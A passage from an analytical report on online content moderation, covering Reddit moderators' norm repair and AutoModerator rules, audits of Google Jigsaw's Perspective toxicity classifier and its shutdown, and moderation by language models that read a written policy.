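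Whether this violates equality is debatable. If every member gets the same warning and the same chance to put things right, the moderators treat people equally up to the point of exclusion. But they also decide what counts as refusing. A member who sincerely thinks a rule is unfair, and says so twice, may look to them much like one who enjoys making trouble.

### How norm repair works

Heitmayer borrows the word "repair" from conversation analysis, the close study of how people talk. When a listener doesn't follow, she says "What do you mean?", the speaker rephrases, and the talk goes on. Nobody thinks the conversation has failed. Heitmayer extends this by analogy to broken norms. On the invented computer-help forum, where a regular sneered at a newcomer for answering too quickly, a repair might go like this:

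1. **Breach.** The regular posts the sneer.
2. **Warning.** A moderator tells him that the forum doesn't allow people to mock beginners and asks him to rewrite the comment.
3. **Response.** He apologises and rewrites it, which completes the repair, or he ignores the warning, or he sneers at the moderator as well.
4. **Temporary ban.** If he has refused, the moderator bars him for a week. Because the ban ends, it works as a more expensive warning, and he can come back and behave differently.

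If a user returns after a warning and behaves the same way, and does so again after the next warning, the moderators will conclude that the user is acting in bad faith and ban them.

On this account, a good discussion needs people who mostly follow the norms and some way to repair breaches, so a thread that contains a rude remark and an apology can still be good. Goddard argues that without repair, people could not learn from their breaches and contribute usefully to later discussions. The interviews are good evidence that moderators work with this idea in mind, but much weaker evidence that warnings improve anyone's behavior, which would take an experiment to establish.

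The third step may also often end less neatly than it does in the example. *Conversational repairs on Reddit* (2025) found that users often start to repair ordinary misunderstandings, but that many of these repairs are never completed. If the same is true of warnings, moderators will often get no reply, which could mean contempt, embarrassment or that the person has logged off.

### What a score for one comment leaves out

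Suppose two members of the forum each write "Did you even read the manual, genius?" and the classifier gives both comments 0.74. One has answered questions there for six years and apologises within the hour. The other has already had two warnings this month and responds to a third with an insult. Moderators like those Heitmayer describes would probably keep the first member and exclude the second. The classifier scores only the text, so it cannot distinguish between the two members.

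Some of the missing information is easy to add. Software can store a member's past warnings and bans, and a rule can treat a third offence more harshly than a first. A member's willingness to correct herself is harder to represent, because it shows only in her response to a warning, after the classifier has scored her comment. If a filter silently hides every comment scoring above 0.8, it removes the rudeness, but moderators never find out who would have apologised. A rule that sends a warning instead gives members a chance to apologise, though a person or another program then has to read their replies.

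The purpose of the community is missing too. In *Towards Intersectional Moderation*, Gilbert (2023) describes r/AskHistorians, a subreddit for questions about history. Its libertarian founder favoured a hands-off approach when he started it in 2011, but early members came to expect in-depth, comprehensive answers, and the community now has a reputation for strict moderation. A cheerful one-line reply would fall short of its standard, even though a toxicity classifier would score it near zero. The same reply might be welcome on a subreddit for jokes. In *The Internet's Hidden Rules*, Chandrasekharan, Samory and colleagues (2018) studied comments that moderators had removed and found that some norms hold across Reddit while others belong to a single community.

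Researchers' measures have a similar gap. *Textual indicators of deliberative dialogue* (2023) reviewed 67 studies and found 123 text-based measures of the quality of online dialogue. These had high construct validity, meaning they captured the idea they were meant to capture, only for civility and rationality. Their criterion validity, or agreement with an outside standard, was low. Civility and rationality are also the norms on which Heitmayer's moderators agreed with the theory, so a platform that scores civility is measuring something moderators care about, but the score is a case of narrowing because it leaves out repair.

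Language models may allow software to measure more of what makes a conversation good. Puschmann (2026), in *Can AI Gauge Deliberative Quality?*, tested several open models and applied the one with the best balance of accuracy and cost to 64,223 German-language comments about climate change on X. The models could reliably recognise storytelling, emotion, civility and reasoning. This improves on the measures in the 2023 review and weakens any claim that software can measure only politeness. Moderators still can't use these measures to predict what someone will do after a warning.

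A removal rule also can't act on good comments. According to *Mind Your Ps and Qs* (2025), Reddit's moderators have tools for punishment, and some have asked for help finding and rewarding contributions they want more of. The paper introduces a "Positive Queue", an addition to Reddit's moderation interface that shows moderators desirable posts. If encouraging good answers is part of what moderators mean by a good community, even a perfect filter for bad comments would not be enough.

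### AutoModerator and its keyword rules

Reddit's moderators were writing automated rules long before they had language models. Chad Birch, a moderator of r/gaming, built a program called AutoModerator to help with his workload, and Reddit adopted it across the site in 2015. In *Human-Machine Collaboration for Content Regulation*, Jhaver, Birman and colleagues (2019) studied how moderators used it. They worked as Reddit moderators for more than a year and interviewed 16 others, some from subreddits with millions of subscribers, such as r/politics and r/space.

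An AutoModerator rule is a short piece of text in a settings file. The moderator specifies where to look (such as the title or body of a post), which words or patterns of characters to look for, and what to do when there is a match. A rule might remove every comment that contains any of thirty slurs and send the writer a message. This rule's proxy is the presence of a listed word, and its threshold is a single match.

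MIT Technology Review's *Reddit’s automoderator is the future of the internet, and deeply imperfect* (2019) describes a typical mistake. In 2016, when people wanted to discuss Donald Trump's remark about grabbing women by the genitals, AutoModerator flagged their posts for containing the offensive words they were discussing. The rule was meant to stop abuse, so applying it to discussion of the news was over-reach. Users had to ask moderators to restore their posts, which Jhaver said frustrated them. AutoModerator also could not read images, so an offensive meme with a harmless title would get past it.

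Moderators still valued AutoModerator. Robert Peck, who helped run r/pics and r/aww, called it his "most powerful tool". It couldn't check the pictures, but it could check their titles, and he had noticed that spam accounts often used parentheses. There is nothing wrong with parentheses in themselves, but they seem to have worked as a proxy for spam because Peck knew his subreddits and could change the rule when spammers changed their habits.

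Moderators corrected errors by reinstating individual posts when somebody complained, and by rewriting the rule if the same mistake kept coming up. Both fixes depend on somebody noticing the error. Complaints will undercount the errors, because a writer who never realises that a comment has gone, or can't be bothered to ask, won't complain. Venkatagiri (2020), summarising the study in *The Case of Reddit Automoderator*, lists among its findings a need for audit tools that moderators could use to tune AutoModerator. *ModSandbox* (2022) later presented such a tool, which predicts where a rule is likely to go wrong so that moderators can improve it.

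*ModSandbox* also explains why moderators of small communities stick with keyword filters while large companies use machine learning. Moderators can fit a filter's conditions to their own community, predict what it will do, and explain its mistakes to members. Bluesky's staff have much less control over the classifier they buy from Hive. A subreddit's keyword filter is a much cruder proxy for the community's goal, but the moderators who know that goal can edit the filter themselves.

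That control is only as good as the people who hold it. Daily Dot's *Reddit mods are censoring dozens of words from r/technology posts* reports that a bot on r/technology, which then had more than five million subscribers, was deleting posts that contained any of roughly 50 words, among them "NSA", "net neutrality" and "Bitcoin". Members had no access to the list. A user called creq pieced it together by looking for words that were suspiciously rare on the subreddit. Whatever trouble the moderators wanted to avoid, a forum about technology that drops every post on net neutrality has lost a good part of its subject. (Reddit has since begun to have a language model interpret the intent of a community's rules, in a tool called Rules Hub, as Loupia (2026) reports in *Reddit lance un hub IA pour aider les modérateurs*.)

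### What members value

Moderators are a small minority of a community, and other members may want something different. Weld, Zhang and Althoff (*Making Online Communities ‘Better’*, 2021) asked 212 members of 627 subreddits to describe in their own words what they valued there, and sorted the 1,481 responses into 29 kinds of value under nine headings. Their much larger survey, *What Makes Online Communities ‘Better’?* (2022), used a slightly altered list of nine values. Between May and July 2021, 2,769 people ranked these values by importance for individual subreddits, 2,151 in total.

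On average, respondents put the quality of content first, and community size and members' say in moderators' decisions last. Safety, defined in the survey as the absence of offensive or harassing behaviour, came about fifth of nine. It is the value closest to what a toxicity score measures. But safety was the most important value in 171 communities and the least important in 176. Only 404 communities had three or more respondents, so many of these results probably come from one or two people and may reflect personal taste as much as differences between communities. Differences between types of community are more reliable. News communities, for instance, placed trustworthiness 2.62 points higher than meme communities did on an eight-point scale.

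Members of the same subreddit also disagreed about how safe it was. On an 11-point scale, their ratings of its current safety differed from the community's average by 2.67 points, compared with 1.81 for the other values. Weld and colleagues suggest that members who have suffered abuse see the community as less safe than other members do. If so, a platform that tracks average toxicity could report a healthy community while a few of its members are miserable.

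A platform can't easily infer these values from the data it already holds. Weld and colleagues trained a model to distinguish communities in the top quarter for a given value from those in the bottom quarter, using 14 features that software can count, such as a subreddit's age and size. Given one community from each group, the model would rank them correctly about 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

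Upvotes are another way to find out what people like. *Uncovering the Internet's Hidden Values* (2024) extracted values from highly upvoted comments in 80 subreddits. In comments from 2016, the most widespread values were humour, relatability and concision. Respect and helpfulness were less widespread, and accuracy and expertise less widespread still. But upvotes are also a proxy, since people may reward a good joke without thinking that a thread full of jokes is a good discussion. Surveys can ask about things that comments don't show. *How Conversational Structure and Style Shape Online Community Experiences* (2025) asked members whether they felt at home in a subreddit and whether they could count on others there for help.

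### Whose account this is

In interviews, moderators describe their work as they understand it, and perhaps as they would like it to look. A moderator who says he always warns before he bans may be remembering the cases that went well. Moderators also differ from the people they moderate. In the 2022 survey, they ranked safety and engagement higher than other members of the same communities did, and democracy lower. Weld and colleagues describe moderators as wanting their communities to be 56.7% less democratic, which makes the difference sound more drastic than it is. Both groups wanted slightly more democracy, with moderators averaging 0.15 and other members 0.35 on a scale that seems to run from −1 (less democracy) to +1 (more).

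Moderators also disagree with one another more than a summary of interviews can suggest. Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026), in *The Gray Area*, examined 4.3 million entries from the moderation logs of 24 subreddits over five years and found that moderators applying the same rules in the same community disputed one case in seven. A platform that trains a classifier on moderators' decisions will have to settle such cases somehow, and taking the majority view would hide the dispute.

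The people with the most reason to contradict the moderators are mostly absent from this research. In *Collective Intelligence Online*, Abonizio, Goldberg and colleagues (2026) studied 13 communities on five platforms, but they included only 13 members alongside 26 moderators. Banned users are harder to reach. In *Punishment and Its Discontents*, a study of permanent bans in the game *League of Legends*, Kou (2021) noted how little anyone knew about what being banned is like for players. This matters for norm repair in particular, because moderators described people as acting in "bad faith" when those people weren't there to respond. Some may have refused every chance to put things right, and others may never have understood what the warning was about.

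## Audits of toxicity classifiers

A toxicity classifier judges only a piece of text, while a moderator can also watch how a member responds to a warning. The best-documented classifier is Perspective API, a free scoring service that Google's Jigsaw unit launched in 2017 and will shut down on 31 December 2026. At its peak, it handled 500 million requests a day, and the New York Times and other large publishers built it into their comment systems. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that used or studied it. Researchers tested it or compared other classifiers with it in 83 of them, used it to evaluate language models in 61, measured how people talk online with it in 50, and used it to filter training text for language models in 29. They criticised the tool itself in the other 18.

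### From better conversations to toxicity

*The fabrics of machine moderation* (Rieder and Skop, 2021) reconstructs the history of Perspective from interviews, documentation and public code. The project began when Jigsaw staff met women targeted by the Gamergate harassment campaign. The staff concluded that abuse stops people from expressing themselves or makes them give up on conversations. They cited a survey in which 27% of American internet users said they had decided not to post something after seeing someone harassed. Jigsaw then offered the service to anyone who wanted to "host better conversations online".

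That history explains why Jigsaw defined toxicity as a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment" likely to make people leave a discussion. The definition fairly describes what had happened to the women, but it is a narrow measure of better conversation.

Jigsaw also tried to measure qualities other than toxicity. The New York Times shared 16 million comments that its staff had moderated since 2007, and Jigsaw used them to train eight further models, including "incoherent", "unsubstantial" and "likely to reject". Some other news outlets used "likely to reject" to promote good discussion. But the newspaper's moderators had tagged comments to get through their daily work rather than to train software, and a former editor told Rieder and Skop that most rejected comments carried only the tag "inflammatory". *Six Attributes of Unhealthy Conversations* (2020) later introduced a dataset of about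 44,000 comments labelled for subtler faults, such as being dismissive, condescending or sarcastic. Toxicity nevertheless remained Perspective's main model, and most research used only that score.

What counted as toxic changed again when Jigsaw wrote instructions for the crowd workers who labelled its training data. The public definition covered only comments that were both rude and likely to make someone leave a discussion, but under the instructions workers could label a comment toxic for either reason, including if it was "otherwise somewhat likely to make a user leave a discussion". Four invented comments from the computer-help forum show the difference.

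| Comment | Rude? | Likely to make someone leave? | Public definition | Labelling instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "You're a moron. Get off this forum." | Yes | Yes | Toxic | Toxic |
| "You muppet, you've plugged it in upside down again." (to an old friend) | Yes | No | Not toxic | Toxic |
| "Please note that beginners' questions rarely get an answer here." | No | Yes | Not toxic | Toxic |
| "Try another cable first." | No | No | Not toxic | Not toxic |

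Suppose that of every 1,000 comments, 60 are rude, 40 are likely to make someone leave, and 25 are both. The public definition, which requires both traits, covers 25 comments, while the instructions, which require only one, cover 75. The instructions also lowered the threshold from "likely" to "somewhat likely". A classifier trained on such labels will probably learn to detect rude banter better than polite brush-offs that make people leave, because rudeness shows in the words, while the effect of a brush-off depends on who reads it. A forum owner who had read only the public definition would then find more banter among the high-scoring comments than she expected, and few of the brush-offs.

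Hartmann and colleagues also question whether toxicity makes people leave. They cite evidence that toxic conversations on Twitter attract more replies, and a field experiment in which hiding toxic posts reduced the time people spent on social media. These findings don't refute Jigsaw's original observation, because an argument can keep many people engaged while driving out the person under attack. But Jigsaw's definition treats making people leave as a property of the text, even though whether someone leaves depends on the reader.

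### How a comment became a number

At least ten workers rated each comment on a four-point scale from "very toxic" to "not toxic", and Jigsaw merged their ratings into one label. Neither the workers nor the finished classifier saw the surrounding conversation. *A study towards contextual understanding of toxicity in online conversations* describes controlled experiments in which people judged a higher proportion of comments toxic when they could see the context. Scoring without context therefore lets through remarks that are hostile only as replies to what came before, in addition to hiding friendly insults. Perspective also processed only the first 501 characters of a text, so an insult at the end of a long comment had no effect on the score. Its published documentation did not mention this limit.

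Jigsaw's toxicity score ran from 0 to 1. *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020), a widely used test of how readily language models produce toxic text, treats the score as a probability because Jigsaw had calibrated the model. Hartmann and colleagues call it uncalibrated because Jigsaw normalised it against a set of comments that was half toxic and half not. Both descriptions can be true, since a score calibrated on an even mixture is a probability only for that mixture. Taken at face value, a score of 0.8 means odds of 4 to 1 that a comment is toxic when half of all comments are. On a site where 5% of comments are toxic, the starting odds are 1 to 19 instead of 1 to 1, so the same score means odds of 4 to 19, or a probability of about 17%. A site owner who hides everything above 0.8, believing that four in five such comments are toxic, may be badly wrong.

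Perspective supplied only a proxy for toxicity, and Jigsaw let each customer choose the threshold, the action and whether to automate it. *RealToxicityPrompts* counts a text as toxic if it scores above 0.5, while other researchers used 0.7, often without reporting the threshold. The Spanish newspaper El País warned people before they posted. The New York Times and Jigsaw built an interface with a slider that let moderators select comments in bulk, and a browser extension called Tune let readers choose how much toxicity they wanted to see. Jigsaw's documentation advised against fully automated moderation because the models would always make some mistakes.

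### Identity terms and dialect

Jigsaw's staff published one of the first audits. Early versions of their classifier gave a high toxicity score to the sentence "I am a gay man". In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017) traced the error to the training data, 127,820 comments from the pages where Wikipedia's editors talk to one another. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but in only 0.5% of all comments. If about 9.6% of the training comments were toxic, as in the test set, then more than half of the comments containing "gay" were toxic. The classifier learned a real pattern in the abuse on those pages and applied it to people describing themselves.

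Dixon and colleagues generated 77,000 test sentences by putting identity terms into templates. Half were harmless ("I am a ___ person, ask me anything") and half were toxic ("I hate all ___"). A fair classifier should make mistakes equally often whichever term fills the gap. To reduce the bias, they added 4,620 harmless passages from Wikipedia articles that contained the worst-affected terms to the training data. As a control, they added the same number of random passages to another copy of the data. They trained the classifier ten times on each version.

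The summed differences in false-positive rates between terms fell from 74.1 to 52.9 with the chosen passages and rose slightly, to 77.7, with the random ones. Performance on ordinary comments hardly changed. The remedy helped, but more than two thirds of the unevenness remained. It could also help only with the 51 terms on the list. Rieder and Skop point out that the list covered ethnicity, sexual orientation, age and disability but had no markers of class.

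If a classifier gives harmless comments containing the word "gay" high toxicity scores, who is harmed, if anyone, depends on how the site uses the scores. Dixon and colleagues imagine a site that removes comments above a threshold, which makes it harder to discuss anything where the word would naturally come up. On another site, staff review all comments before publication, starting with the highest scores. Harmless comments containing "gay" would then appear sooner, and others would wait longer. If that site published each batch all at once, the error might affect nobody.

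Dialect bias is harder to tackle with a word list. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019), Sap, Card and colleagues found that classifiers tend to give higher toxicity scores to African-American English. They proposed drawing annotators' attention to a writer's likely dialect and race before they judged the text. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), Welbl, Glaese and colleagues found that a classifier was more likely to label tweets toxic if they were in African-American English than if they were in what linguists call White-aligned English. A difference in flagging rates does not by itself prove error, because the two sets of tweets may also differ in content. To separate bias from differences in content, researchers need people who understand both dialects to rate the same texts.

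Words that a group has reclaimed cause a related problem. *Fighting Hate Speech, Silencing Drag Queens?* (Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes, 2021) studied drag queens' posts, and Hartmann and colleagues cite it as evidence that Perspective disproportionately flags LGBTQ content and reclaimed slurs. The invented forum made this kind of mistake when it hid the friendly greeting on its first day. Dixon's remedy would probably do little to fix it, because encyclopedia articles contain many neutral sentences about gay people but hardly any mock insults between friends.

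The errors also vary by language. Perspective scored an abusive Hindi word at 0.10 and the same insult in English at 0.97, and it rated German text as more toxic than comparable text from elsewhere. Hartmann and colleagues stress that outsiders can measure such differences but can't explain them. Jigsaw did not document who its annotators were or exactly which comments they had labelled, so nobody outside the company can tell whether a dialect scores high because of the annotators, their instructions or the texts they saw. Dixon and colleagues could find the cause of the "gay man" error because they had the data.

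### What the score misses

In a 2025 article, *Incivility or Invalidity?*, Gervais, Dye and Chin compared Perspective's scores for tweets by members of the US Congress with human judgments of whether the tweets were uncivil. They tried every threshold and measured the result with F1, which combines two shares:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

P is the share of flagged tweets that are uncivil, and R is the share of uncivil tweets that the rule flags. A perfect rule scores 1. Hartmann and colleagues report that Perspective's best score at any threshold was 0.33. A rule would get that score if it flagged half of the uncivil tweets and only a quarter of the tweets it flagged were uncivil.

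The result seriously undermines studies that used Perspective to measure political incivility. It is weaker evidence about how well Perspective measures toxicity, because Jigsaw never defined the score as a measure of incivility, and a politician can be uncivil in ways that would not make anybody leave a discussion. Hartmann and colleagues repeatedly found researchers using toxicity scores to study hate speech, incivility or the safety of a language model without saying that toxicity was a different construct. A platform also substitutes toxicity for incivility when it announces a campaign for civil debate and buys a toxicity classifier.

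Perspective also systematically missed implicit hate speech, which has no hostile vocabulary and which readers recognise only if they have the background knowledge. It could detect antisemitism only at a very basic level. It also wrongly marked as toxic comments that quoted hateful language to argue against it. In *Critical Perspectives*, Piedras, Rosenblatt and Wilkins (2023) built a benchmark of toxic language that existing tests had overlooked and found serious shortcomings in several categories. Narrowing and over-reach can thus occur in the same classifier, since both come from its reliance on words.

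Some of the remaining error comes less from the classifier than from giving everyone the same score. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* reports that tuning classifiers such as Perspective to individual users improved accuracy by 86% on average. If people disagree that much about what is toxic, a single score will be wrong for some readers on many comments, however good the training data. Personal tuning suits a filter like Tune, where each reader decides what to see, but it can't determine what a forum should remove for everyone.

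### The same text, a different score

Slurs and coded language change, so Jigsaw had good reason to retrain Perspective. But it did not announce every update, and customers could not stay with an older version. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) measured the effect of these updates by rescoring the roughly 100,000 sentence openings, or prompts, in *RealToxicityPrompts*, whose published scores dated from before September 2020. When they did this in February 2023, the number of prompts scoring above 0.5 had fallen from 21,744 to 11,676. They report a 49% fall, though those counts give 46%. About 10,000 prompts had moved from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 had moved the other way.

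Many of the changes were improvements. The toxicity score for a sentence about Semen Padang Football Club, an Indonesian team, fell from 0.87 to 0.01, and the score for "Are you developing an IoT product" (IoT stands for Internet of Things) fell from 0.78 to 0.02. Most of the largest increases were for prompts containing swear words or slurs in unusual forms, which the old version had missed.

The figure may overstate how much more lenient Perspective became with ordinary comments. *RealToxicityPrompts* took 25,000 sentences from each quarter of the old scale, so it contains far more high-scoring sentences than a random sample of web text would. Some were included only because the old version had overrated them. Almost any new version with different errors would score those sentences lower, even if it were just as strict on average. Manheim and Garrabrant describe this regressional effect,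 which here results from how the dataset was sampled.

If Jigsaw retrained its model and scores fell, a platform with a threshold fixed at 0.5 would begin to leave up comments that it used to hide, although nobody at the platform had changed anything. On a dashboard, this could look identical to Goodhart drift, even though the cause is different. A fall in average toxicity scores might mean that members had become kinder, that they had learned to avoid certain words, or that Jigsaw had retrained the model.

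Comparisons between language models also became less reliable. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the outputs of 37 models in HELM, a public benchmark that had been running for about six months. The share of toxic outputs changed for 13 models, and 24 models changed rank. One OpenAI model moved from 35th place to 23rd even though its outputs were the same. They recommend that anyone who keeps such a ranking should rescore a fixed set of control texts whenever a new model is added, and rescore everything if the control results have changed. A platform could use the same check on a classifier run by another company.

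Some of a classifier's decisions depend on chance in its original training, even if the vendor never retrains it. Training starts from random values set by a number called the seed. In *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024) trained toxicity classifiers that differed only in the seed and were about equally accurate. For around 30% of the texts, the decision could change with the seed. This figure seems to include every text on which the models did not all give the same decision, so any two models would differ less often. Decisions sometimes differed even on texts that all human annotators had labelled the same way, so the differences were not confined to hard cases. They were also more common for texts on LGBTQ topics than for texts tagged as misogynistic or misandrist.

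Gomez and colleagues compare this arbitrariness to a judge flipping a coin, though they acknowledge that the comparison is imperfect because a deployed classifier gives the same answer each time. Someone whose comment is removed could not learn why even from a full account of the policy, since an equally good classifier trained on the same data under the same policy might have left it up.

### Training a language model against the score

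Most audits examine a classifier while nobody is trying to lower its scores. The 2021 experiment by Welbl and colleagues is the clearest test here of what happens when somebody tries. The experiment is now dated, because its language model had 1.4 billion parameters and could do little more than continue a text. Its results don't show how toxic current models are, but the mechanism is still of interest.

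Welbl and colleagues, who worked at DeepMind, reduced the model's toxicity scores in three ways:

- They removed documents that Perspective scored above 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05 from the training data, which left 85%, 57% or 22% of the documents.
- They had the finished model write up to four continuations of a prompt and stopped at the first one that a second toxicity classifier scored below 0.01. If none did, they kept the lowest-scoring.
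- They used an existing method to steer the model, as it wrote, towards text that a small classifier predicted to be harmless.

Researchers measured toxicity as the field then did, by how often at least one of 25 continuations of a prompt scored above 0.5 on Perspective. The strongest combinations of detoxification methods cut this rate from 87% to 8% for toxic prompts and from 44% to 1% for harmless ones.

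Next they had people rate 300 continuations from each version, with at least three annotators for each text. They included extra high-scoring texts, which would otherwise have been too rare to study, and weighted the results to compensate. The annotators' average toxicity ratings also fell, roughly in step with the score, so optimising the score had served the goal of reducing toxicity, at least up to that point.

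The high scores, however, had become much less reliable. Among continuations that Perspective scored above 0.75, people found far fewer toxic than the scores implied, and the gap widened as the interventions became stronger. After the strongest interventions, most of the texts Perspective still rated as likely toxic were false alarms. For the model trained on the most heavily filtered data, 30.2% of the continuations scoring above 0.5 contained the word "gay".

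Part of this is a base-rate effect, since false alarms make up more of the high scores as real toxicity becomes rarer. It still counts as Goodhart drift, because selecting on the score made toxic text rare and left the errors behind. The experiment looks closer to what Majka and El-Mhamdi call the benign result than to the strong one, since average toxicity kept falling while the score became a poor guide to the remaining text. Welbl and colleagues did not try to lower the scores further, and they doubted that doing so would bring any more real improvement.

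They also found harmful effects that the toxicity score did not measure. The model trained on the most heavily filtered data predicted ordinary text only about as well as an unfiltered model with a third as many parameters. Its predictions worsened more for text about women actors than for text about men, more for text about Hispanic Americans than about European Americans, and more for tweets in African-American English than for tweets in White-aligned English. Along with the abuse, the filter had removed many harmless texts by or about these groups, which left the model fewer examples to train on. Audits had already found that the classifier flagged harmless text of this kind, and filtering with it carried the problem into a model that nobody had designed for moderation.

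When Welbl and colleagues gave the filtered model prompts in African-American English, Perspective rated at least one continuation toxic for 22% of the prompts, compared with 14% for prompts in White-aligned English. Human raters found little toxicity in either group and no clear difference between them. They rated only 100 texts for each combination of model and dialect, so they could have missed a small difference, but the result suggests that some of the gap in Perspective's scores came from the classifier.

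The experiment shows how selection affects a score, not how resourceful people respond to a filter, because a language model in training isn't trying to get past one. The practice it examined was common, though. Lucy Vasserman of Jigsaw said in Tech Brew's *How Google’s forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer* that Google, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic had all used Perspective to evaluate their models. She also warned that developers who filter training data too heavily can lose text about certain identities. Hartmann and colleagues add that if developers use the same tool to filter the data and grade the finished model, the grade can't reveal the tool's mistakes. For example, a model trained on no friendly uses of "queer" will not use the word, and Perspective will give it a better score as a result.

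### In Perspective's defence

Jigsaw made much of the evidence against Perspective possible. Its own staff published the "gay man" error and a way to measure it. The company later released about two million comments labeled for toxicity and mentions of identity, so that others could test for the same bias, and ran a public competition to reduce it. It also let outside researchers query the classifier for free. Hartmann and colleagues accept that this openness skews the record. Researchers cannot examine closed commercial rivals in the same way, so the long list of known faults in Perspective does not show that it was worse than they are.

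On a sample of posts meant to represent one day on Twitter, Perspective detected hate speech more accurately than academic models did, though it still performed very poorly. However, Hanley and Durumeric (2025) trained a classifier that beat Perspective on a test set from the Civil Comments data that Jigsaw had released. A better score on that test shows that a model reproduces the labels more accurately, but it does not show whether the labels capture toxicity.

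Several of the worst outcomes would also have required customers to ignore Jigsaw's advice. Vasserman described flagging comments for review as the normal use, and a newspaper that uses the score to decide which comments its moderators read first can tolerate many false alarms. But Jigsaw could not enforce its advice, and a free service that returns a single number makes it very easy to set a threshold and skip human review.

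The audits are limited because researchers design them to find faults. Templates with identity terms and collections of reclaimed slurs show where a classifier fails, but not how often it fails on a typical day's comments or how many insults it catches. Hartmann and colleagues concede that their review may not reflect situations where Perspective worked well.

### The shutdown and what should replace it

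Rieder and Skop asked in 2021 what would happen if Google stopped Perspective. In its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Jigsaw says that AI has advanced, there is less demand for a separate toxicity tool, and customers will get no direct help in moving to another. It stopped accepting requests for access in February 2026, but researchers kept using the service. In May, Singh, Mondal and Menczer (2026) published a study of posts on X during the 2024 US election that relied on Perspective for its toxicity scores.

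After the end of the year, nobody will be able to repeat such a measurement or score new texts with the classifier. Hartmann and colleagues have therefore saved its scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, which they collected between May and August 2026. They have also asked Jigsaw to release the models and the labelling guidelines. They propose ten requirements for any successor, each responding to something that went wrong.

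| Requirement | What a successor should do | What went wrong with Perspective |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Give each version a permanent label that users can cite | Jigsaw retrained it without always saying so |
| Validity | State what the tool measures and where that stops applying | Researchers used it for incivility and hate speech |
| Context | Take account of the speaker, the target and the earlier conversation | It scored isolated text |
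| Uncertainty | Report how far people agree about a text | Its score reflected an artificial half-toxic mixture |
| Languages | Test each language and publish the results separately | Its accuracy varied widely between languages |
| Independence | Belong to no single company, and never grade models trained on its own labels | One firm controlled it, and it graded models built with its help |
| Transparency | Publish the model, the training data and the labelling instructions | Outsiders could not explain its biases |
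| Legitimacy | Define toxicity with the communities affected and keep a record of disagreement | Jigsaw merged annotators' ratings into one label |
| Accountability | Let independent auditors test it continually, and publish their findings and the fixes | Systematic errors could go unnoticed |
| Sustainability | Draw funds from several institutions | One company's decision ended it |

According to Hartmann and colleagues, no available classifier meets even the first two. Detoxify, the most popular open alternative, was trained on Jigsaw's data and so reflects Jigsaw's idea of toxicity. OpenAI's free moderation service can change while keeping the same name, much as Perspective did. Newer models that read a written policy can apply a customer's own definition, but the quality of that definition depends on whoever writes it.

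The requirements also conflict with one another. A tool that considers who is speaking, who the target is and what they said before must collect personal information about them, and publishing details about annotators exposes the annotators. The people a leak would harm most are often the ones the classifier has treated worst. Funding is another obstacle, because language keeps changing and a classifier needs testing for as long as anyone uses it, while research grants usually run out much sooner. Hartmann and colleagues don't estimate what a successor would cost.

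## Audits of language models that read the written policy

A site that used Perspective applied Jigsaw's idea of toxicity, even if that idea suited the site's own goal poorly. Platforms can now give a language model their written rules and ask it whether a post breaks them. *Policy-as-Prompt* (Palla, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025), a paper by Spotify staff, named this method.

### From policy to decision without a training set

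A classifier learns a policy only from posts that annotators have labelled. When the policy changes, the labels go out of date, and redoing them is often impractical. With policy-as-prompt, the computer-help forum would work like this:

1. The owners write a policy in ordinary sentences: "Hide comments that belittle another member. Swearing is fine if it isn't aimed at anyone."
2. An engineer puts the policy into a prompt, the text that a language model receives as its instructions, perhaps with a few examples of comments to hide and to keep.
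3. The software adds a new comment and asks whether it breaks the policy.
4. If the model answers yes, the software hides the comment.

The owners change the rule by editing a sentence in the written policy. The policy is the construct, and the model's answer is the proxy for it. Some models return a probability instead of a yes or no, so the system may still use a threshold.

The hope is that a language model that reads the written policy will preserve more of the platform's goal. The forum's classifier gave a sneer a much lower score than a helpful warning that contained swearing. A language model might rank the two correctly, because the policy treats belittling and swearing separately. Kath, Badhe and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline*, a survey by Google staff, go further and write that such models can "reason about the intent behind a post"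 and explain why it breaks the rules. If so, software could apply something closer to a standard than to a rule, and make exceptions like the one for a guide dog in a restaurant that bans dogs.

A prompt contains only what somebody has written down, though, and *Decoding the Rule Book* points out that subreddits often rely on implicit standards. The forum's two sentences also don't help the model much with the friendly greeting between two gay members, because the software sends it the comment without any information about who wrote it. The owners could add the thread and the members' history to the prompt, but they would first have to realize that the model needs this context.

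A model's built-in bias also affects how strictly it moderates. Kath and colleagues describe tests of older models in which Flan-T5 and OPT-IML labelled too few texts as abusive, while LLaMA-2-Chat and GPT-3.5 labelled too many. Each model erred in the same direction across several datasets and prompts. The researchers who ran the tests attributed the over-flagging to safety training that favours caution. The developer of such a model therefore partly determines how strict a platform's moderation will be, even though the platform writes the policy. Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, add that a model may receive several layers of instructions, with the developer's ranked above the customer's, which include the platform's policy.

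### Same meaning, different wording

Palla and colleagues tested how much the wording of a policy affects how a language model classifies content. They used 2,115 playlist requests typed by users of a large music platform, each labeled with the policy it broke, if any. They gave the policies to GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and had it choose a category for each request. Then they rewrote the policies without changing their meaning. One version had different punctuation, one had bullet points, one was shorter, one was wordier, and one used phrasing meant for human annotators.

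The bulleted prompt was the most accurate and the wordy one was the least accurate. The repunctuated and shortened prompts had nearly equal accuracy, averaging 78.90% and 78.97% over five runs, yet they produced different answers for some of the same requests. Two prompts that are each wrong on 21% of requests could disagree on as many as 42% of them if their errors never coincided. A change in punctuation can produce arbitrary differences similar to those Gomez and colleagues found among classifiers that differed only in their random seed.

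Adding words without adding content did not help. Accuracy rose on average when the researchers gave the model successively fuller policies, with more facts and examples, though the effect varied between categories. This gives platforms a reason to add such detail to their policies.

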